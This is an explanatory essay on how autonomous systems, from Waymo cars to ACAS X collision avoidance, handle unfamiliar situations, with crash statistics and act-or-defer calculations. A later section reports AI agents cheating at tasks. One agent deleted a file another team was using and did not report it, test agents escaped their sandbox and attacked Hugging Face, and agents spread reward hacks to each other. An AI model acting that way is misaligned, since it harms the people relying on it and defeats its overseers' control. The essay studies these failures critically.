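This looks like KataGo's trouble with rings, where training on known examples left the program vulnerable to slightly different ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the number of incidents doesn't show whether they became rarer per mile. But both cases involve many copies of one program, so a layout of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. This seems to have happened seven times on 18 May.

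Companies hope that models with broader knowledge will cope better with such scenes. In December 2025 Waymo described a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Waymo had trained it with Google's Gemini to interpret rare situations. One example was a burning vehicle ahead, where the car may have room to drive past but it is wiser to turn round. Such a model has probably learned what cones and closure signs are for. It also has to use that knowledge quickly, because a car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second.

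### Crash rates over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table gives approximate numbers of crashes, calculated from the published differences.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
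|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. Among collisions between vehicles, the improvement was greatest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes instead of the expected 404. It was smallest in rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and even a careful driver cannot always avoid being hit from behind.

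The human figures come from police records and estimates of the distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes. It also counts the vehicles involved instead of the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Comparing the one-in-200 figure with Waymo's crashes per car would make people look twice as safe as they are.

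People also fail to report many crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records and corrects for them, which raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, about 82% below the corrected human rate and 74% below the uncorrected one.

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, even with only three serious crashes. The usual 95% range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, and the human figure is 58. Deaths can't yet be compared precisely, because Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, which would mean only about three in 271 million miles.

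### What the comparison leaves out

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo also did the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution. However, anyone can download the crash counts, which come from reports that the regulator requires, and a journal published an earlier version of the comparison as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

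A more serious limitation is that "human drivers" includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and people in old cars with poor brakes. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are fair, but the data still can't show whether the cars are safer than a careful driver. The figures also don't include driving in much snow or adjust for the time of day, and the human rates exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones.

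The biggest omission from a crash rate is driving failures that don't cause a crash. Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars passed the school buses named in the recall or drove into closed lanes, and a taxi that blocks a street during a power cut doesn't appear in the figures. A company can therefore report 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still lose its permission to use freeways a few months later.

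### Safer on average, and still worse at some things

Even a full count of crashes could fail to reveal a weakness in rare situations, because ordinary situations are much more common. Suppose that 55 of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers happen in ordinary circumstances and 3 in strange ones. A system with 1 serious crash in ordinary circumstances and 9 in strange ones would have 83% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, but three times as many in strange circumstances.

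On those numbers, replacing the human drivers would mean 48 fewer serious crashes, and it would be hard to justify keeping them just because the remaining crashes looked stupid. People also do things that no attentive person would, as the five drivers who passed the bus in Austin did. They mostly do so because they are distracted or in a hurry, while the cars go wrong because they misread the situation.

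The strange failures may still deserve more concern than their number suggests. Road users rely on a shared understanding of what others will do. A child who has seen a car stop for the school bus will probably assume it will stay stopped, so a car that stops and then sets off again may be more dangerous than one that never slowed down. The lack of injuries in an incident may also be partly due to luck, particularly when children are nearby.

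Individual crashes can be hard to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that the child ran out from behind one of those vehicles. A thoughtful driver might have slowed to a crawl in these conditions, but software can start braking sooner than a person once the child appears. We can't tell from the average crash rate whether the driver's caution or the software's faster braking would have mattered more on that street.

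An average is least informative about events that affect the whole fleet. Waymo's cars drove almost all of their 271 million miles on days when only a few cars at a time faced anything unusual. After a large earthquake, all the cars in a city would face dark traffic signals, blocked roads, and police officers directing traffic by hand, quite possibly while the mobile network that connects the cars to remote assistance was down. Human drivers would cope badly too, but each would decide separately what to do, so they wouldn't all make the same mistake.

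## How specialised systems can act safely on their own

Brachman and Levesque want any system that "purports to be autonomous" to have common sense, partly because they think such a system should be able to explain its actions and take advice. They complain that a self-driving car can't tell its passengers why it did something silly, and that passengers can't persuade the car not to do it again.

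Taken literally, though, Brachman and Levesque's rule would ban lifts, which carry strangers all day with no operator and no common sense. A lift's shaft keeps out nearly everything unexpected, the lift won't move with its doors open, and its brakes grip the rails if it goes too fast, whatever the reason. Brachman and Levesque could answer that a lift doesn't purport to be autonomous, since it only goes where people send it. That still leaves the question of how much a machine can do by itself before it needs common sense, which depends on how well its designers can limit what it has to deal with.

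A system that needs help can still be safe, as Waymo's crash figures show. Latapie (2025), in *Common Sense Is All You Need*, treats driverless cars' reliance on remote assistance as a sign that they lack common sense. He predicts that without it, developers will spend more and more for smaller and smaller gains, and never produce a car that can drive anywhere. He may be right that such a car needs common sense, but asking for help can also be common sense, as when a person calls an electrician instead of rewiring the house.

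### Ways of limiting the world

The simplest approach is to restrict where and when the system works, as driverless car companies do with an operational design domain. Physical restrictions are the most reliable. A locked cage keeps people away from a factory robot even if they haven't read the warning in its manual. Warnings are also weaker because Bundy expected people to trust clever machines far outside the machines' competence.

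Designers can also have the system detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over to a person. This works only if the person has time to understand the situation. A driver who has been reading for half an hour, for example, can't safely take over two seconds before a crash.

A simpler machine can take over much faster. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed pairing a sophisticated controller, which nobody can fully check, with a basic one that engineers can check fully. The sophisticated controller runs the system, and the basic one takes over when the system is about to reach a state from which it couldn't recover.

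For example, a warehouse cart might travel at 2 metres a second and have brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs *v*²/2*b* = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, it travels another 0.2 metres first. A backup controller therefore has to brake as soon as something is within 2.2 metres of the front of the cart. It can do this without identifying the object or working out why the main controller was heading for it.

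To act safely on its own, a specialised system needs an action that is nearly always safe. Stopping is usually safe for a cart in a warehouse, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Cruise's taxi did much of its harm during what was meant to be a safety manoeuvre.

### When to act and when to ask

A system that can hand over needs a rule for when to do so. If *p* is the chance that it will make an error, *C* is the cost of an error and *D* is the cost of deferring to someone else, it should act only if

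*p* × *C* < *D*

If an error causes a loss of 1,000 and deferring causes a loss of 5, the system should act only when the chance of error, *p*, is below 5/1,000, or 0.5%. At 0.2%, acting causes an average loss of 2, so the system should act. At 2%, the average loss is 20, so it should defer.

The person who takes over can make mistakes too. If they get 0.3% of cases wrong, the expected loss from deferring becomes 5 + 0.003 × 1,000 = 8, and the threshold rises to 0.8%. *D* can also change. It rose sharply in the San Francisco power cut because so many cars requested help at once.

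The larger difficulty is that the system has to estimate *p*. On familiar inputs, developers can check the estimates by counting errors. If the system gives each of a thousand cases a 1% chance of error, it should get about ten wrong. Developers can't do this for inputs they haven't thought of, where a good estimate matters most.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. The system estimates a 0.1% chance of error for every input, which is correct for the familiar ones, but it gets 20% of the unfamiliar ones wrong. Since 0.1% is below the threshold, it always acts. It makes about 10 errors on the 9,900 familiar inputs and 20 on the 100 unfamiliar ones, so 1% of the inputs account for two-thirds of the errors.

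A detector for unfamiliar inputs would help even if it were far from perfect. The table assumes a detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. For simplicity, it also assumes the person who takes over makes no errors.

| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of deferring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 29,900 | 0 | 29,900 |
| Defer when the detector raises an alarm | 13,405 | 2,875 | 16,280 |
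| Defer on exactly the unfamiliar inputs | 9,900 | 500 | 10,400 |
| Always defer | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

### Why unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect

The obvious detector is the system's own confidence, but a neural network can be most confident about inputs that are nothing like its training data. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs adds up the evidence into a score *z* and converts it into a probability:

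*p*(cat) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A score of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that in a very common type of network, scores generally keep growing in proportion as an input moves further from the training data in a given direction. If such a network gives a pattern a slightly positive score for "cat", it may therefore classify a greatly exaggerated version of the pattern as a cat with near certainty.

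Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training examples, or check whether several separately trained networks disagree. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on increasingly distorted images and other altered data. Groups of networks generally did best, but every method's confidence estimates got less reliable as the data changed more.

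Training a model to estimate how probable each image is, then rejecting the improbable ones, can fail to screen out unfamiliar images. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested this approach with models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kinds of photograph they had trained on.

Some inputs are also unfamiliar only in ways that are hard to measure. KataGo lost its rings on an ordinary board, under ordinary rules, while estimating that it was almost certain to win. Every word in the car wash question is common. A detector that looks for strange pixels or words would miss both cases, because only the way their familiar parts fit together is unusual. To detect that, it would need some grasp of what matters in the situation, which is much of what Brachman and Levesque mean by common sense.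 Their claim is therefore strongest for systems that must recognise the limits of their competence in an open world.

### A collision-avoidance system without common sense

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and others, operates in a much easier environment. It warns of imminent collisions between aircraft and gives instructions for avoiding them. The version for airliners gives pilots short instructions, such as to climb or not to descend, while ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can manoeuvre the aircraft automatically.

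The older system, TCAS, used rules that engineers had written by hand. For ACAS X, they described the problem and had a computer work out the rules in advance. For the vertical instructions, a situation consists mainly of the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until they are close horizontally, and any instruction already in force. The computer divides these quantities into steps, which gives a very large but finite table of situations. It then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet:

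*J*(*s*) = lowest value over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′) ]

*J*(*s*) is the expected future cost of situation *s* if the system gives the best instructions from then on. *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of instruction *a*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that it leads to situation *s*′ a moment later. These probabilities account for pilots who respond late and aircraft that change course unexpectedly.

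With made-up numbers, the penalty might be 10,000 for a near-collision and 10 for an instruction to the pilot. If the chance of a near-collision is 0.05% without an instruction and 0.01% with one, the expected penalty is 5 for giving no instruction and 10 + 1 = 11 for giving one, so the system gives none. A few seconds later the chances might be 2% and 0.1%. The expected penalty is then 200 without an instruction and 10 + 10 = 20 with one, so the system tells the pilot to climb. This is much the same calculation as in the act-or-defer rule, but the probabilities come from a model that engineers can inspect and compare with records of real flights.

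Researchers can also check a specialised system's answers. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically when each instruction is safe, on stated assumptions about how the aircraft move, and proved the result by computer. They then compared their theorem with a version of ACAS X that was still in development, and found situations where the system's advice conflicted with it, without having to wait for two aircraft to get into them.

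Engineers have experimented with replacing the ACAS Xu table, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues showed that these networks can be partly checked. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. That makes 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, but their method could rule out most of them without examining each one. They proved that 42 of the networks never give the all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a certain range. They also found an input for which one network broke a different requirement.

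ACAS X doesn't need common sense because a few numbers capture nearly everything that matters to its task. The right response to a descending aircraft doesn't depend on why it is descending, whereas the right response for a self-driving car behind a stopped school bus depends partly on why the bus has stopped. ACAS X also has few possible actions, and its designers could agree on what counts as failure. The pilots handle everything else, including storms and sick passengers, which require judgement.

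A safety proof holds only under its assumptions, including those about how people will behave. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the collision-avoidance system TCAS told one aircraft's crew to climb and another's to descend, which would have separated them. An air traffic controller who didn't know this told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller, the aircraft collided, and 71 people died. Handing over to a person can therefore make things worse if nobody has settled whose instruction takes priority.

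Limiting what a system can do also leaves gaps in its protection. TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend below about 1,000 feet, where they could be dangerous or constantly interrupt a landing. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at roughly 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's system had announced traffic nearby but, as designed, gave no instruction to avoid it. The restriction may well be right overall, but other safeguards have to prevent collisions below that height.

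### Improvising round the limits

Driving and housework can't be reduced to a few numbers, so it helps to have a versatile system that can improvise when something unexpected happens. But a system that is good at finding ways round obstacles may also find ways round the limits placed on it.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the figures for other models come from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

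| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a file store shared by several programming teams. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

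The results don't suggest that versatility itself causes cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra completed every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games in its better harness, so it is an excellent improviser, yet it cheated least. Differences in training probably matter a great deal. The exact ranking is less certain, because Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that did a thousand such tasks a day would cheat about eight times, though everyday work may offer fewer temptations than a test designed to look for cheating.

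Instructions reduce cheating, but not by enough. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that telling models not to cheat on a set of security exercises, and spelling out the consequences, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Cheating is harder to count outside tests, but *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. A list of known cases can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that the problem isn't confined to one badly designed test.

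Barriers in software can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. ACAS X, by contrast, has no way to look for a gap in its limits, so its designers only have to protect it from accidents and outsiders.

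### A rule that failure is acceptable

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027.

Under the act-or-defer rule, this means treating a broken rule as so harmful that no benefit from finishing the task can outweigh it. This is sensible, particularly because reinforcement learning usually rewards success and gives a model little reason to stop and report that it can't finish. It also makes the model's behaviour easier to predict, which helps whoever supervises it.

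But a model can follow the rule only if it recognises when it is working around something. The agent that deleted another team's file may not have broken any written rule. Someone would have had to forbid it to delete files that other people were using, and then to move them, rename them or fill the disk so that nobody could save anything. People leave most such limits unstated because they expect common sense to supply them. Cyc's staff had the same trouble when they tried to write down every exception to a rule.

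A system can fail by following rules too strictly. A self-driving car that waits forever at a broken red light fails at its task rather than work around a rule. This is usually a better mistake than driving through whenever it seems convenient, and the car can call for help. But for a robot carrying medicine to someone who urgently needs it, waiting might be more dangerous.

Developers can reduce their reliance on a model's judgement by limiting what it can do. If an agent has no permission to delete files, it can't delete the wrong one, barring a flaw in the software. Developers can also check the model's output. It doesn't matter how a model found a mathematical proof if a reliable proof checker accepts it and the theorem is correctly stated. A very versatile system can therefore be safe to use for some purposes if it can affect the outside world only through such a check, though few everyday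 tasks have a check that reliable.

### Specialised tools instead of general agents

Some researchers conclude that we should mostly build specialised tools. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that extremely capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. Companies develop AI for particular tasks, such as translation or circuit design. As they automate more of that development work, they could produce a large range of services, including one that develops new services. Each would have a defined task and limited time and computing power. Together the services could do almost anything, but none would need a goal beyond finishing its current task.

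Drexler therefore attributes generality to the whole collection of services and to the process that extends it. This answers part of Shanahan's argument about multi-specialists, because the collection could grow when a new problem arose. That growth would help less in an emergency, unless the process could develop the new service within seconds.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that AI systems are most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and easier to control when they lack at least one of these. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at predicting protein structures but is narrow and doesn't act by itself, while a driverless car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power used for the most powerful systems and to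 make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three qualities. He argues that powerful tools could still provide most of what people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines.

The main objection is that narrow tools are less useful. Many jobs consist largely of handling unpredictable problems, and a company that has to employ someone to connect ten tools may prefer to buy one agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen adds that agents can also be better at the narrow task itself, because they can choose which information to collect and which calculations are worth doing. If so, competition would make it hard for companies to keep choosing tools voluntarily, which partly explains why Aguirre wants laws. But the objection doesn't show that agents are worth the risk in any particular job, and some jobs, such as preventing mid-air collisions,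 don't need a versatile system.

### What happens when tools are combined

A collection of specialised tools may also become more than that. If a company connects a planning program to others that search the web, write messages and make payments, and lets the planner decide what to do next, it has built something close to a general agent. Regulators who assessed each program separately under the law would miss this. They would have to assess the whole system for Aguirre's three qualities.

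Testing the parts separately can also miss problems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The behaviour carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone else's attempts, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

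Drexler argued that developers could prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different abilities, information and training. Vaid's results show that bad behaviour can spread without any plan to collude. They count less against Drexler's narrow services, because Vaid's agents were general enough to read a teammate's work, understand the trick and apply it elsewhere. A program that only translates invoices could not learn a trick from one that only checks spelling.

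Even very simple programs can produce absurd results when they interact, though. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using automatic pricing for the same biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by nearly 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. The higher price reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone intervened. Any shop assistant would have noticed the problem much sooner, but a maximum price of $1,000 would also have stopped the increases without requiring either program to estimate the book's value.
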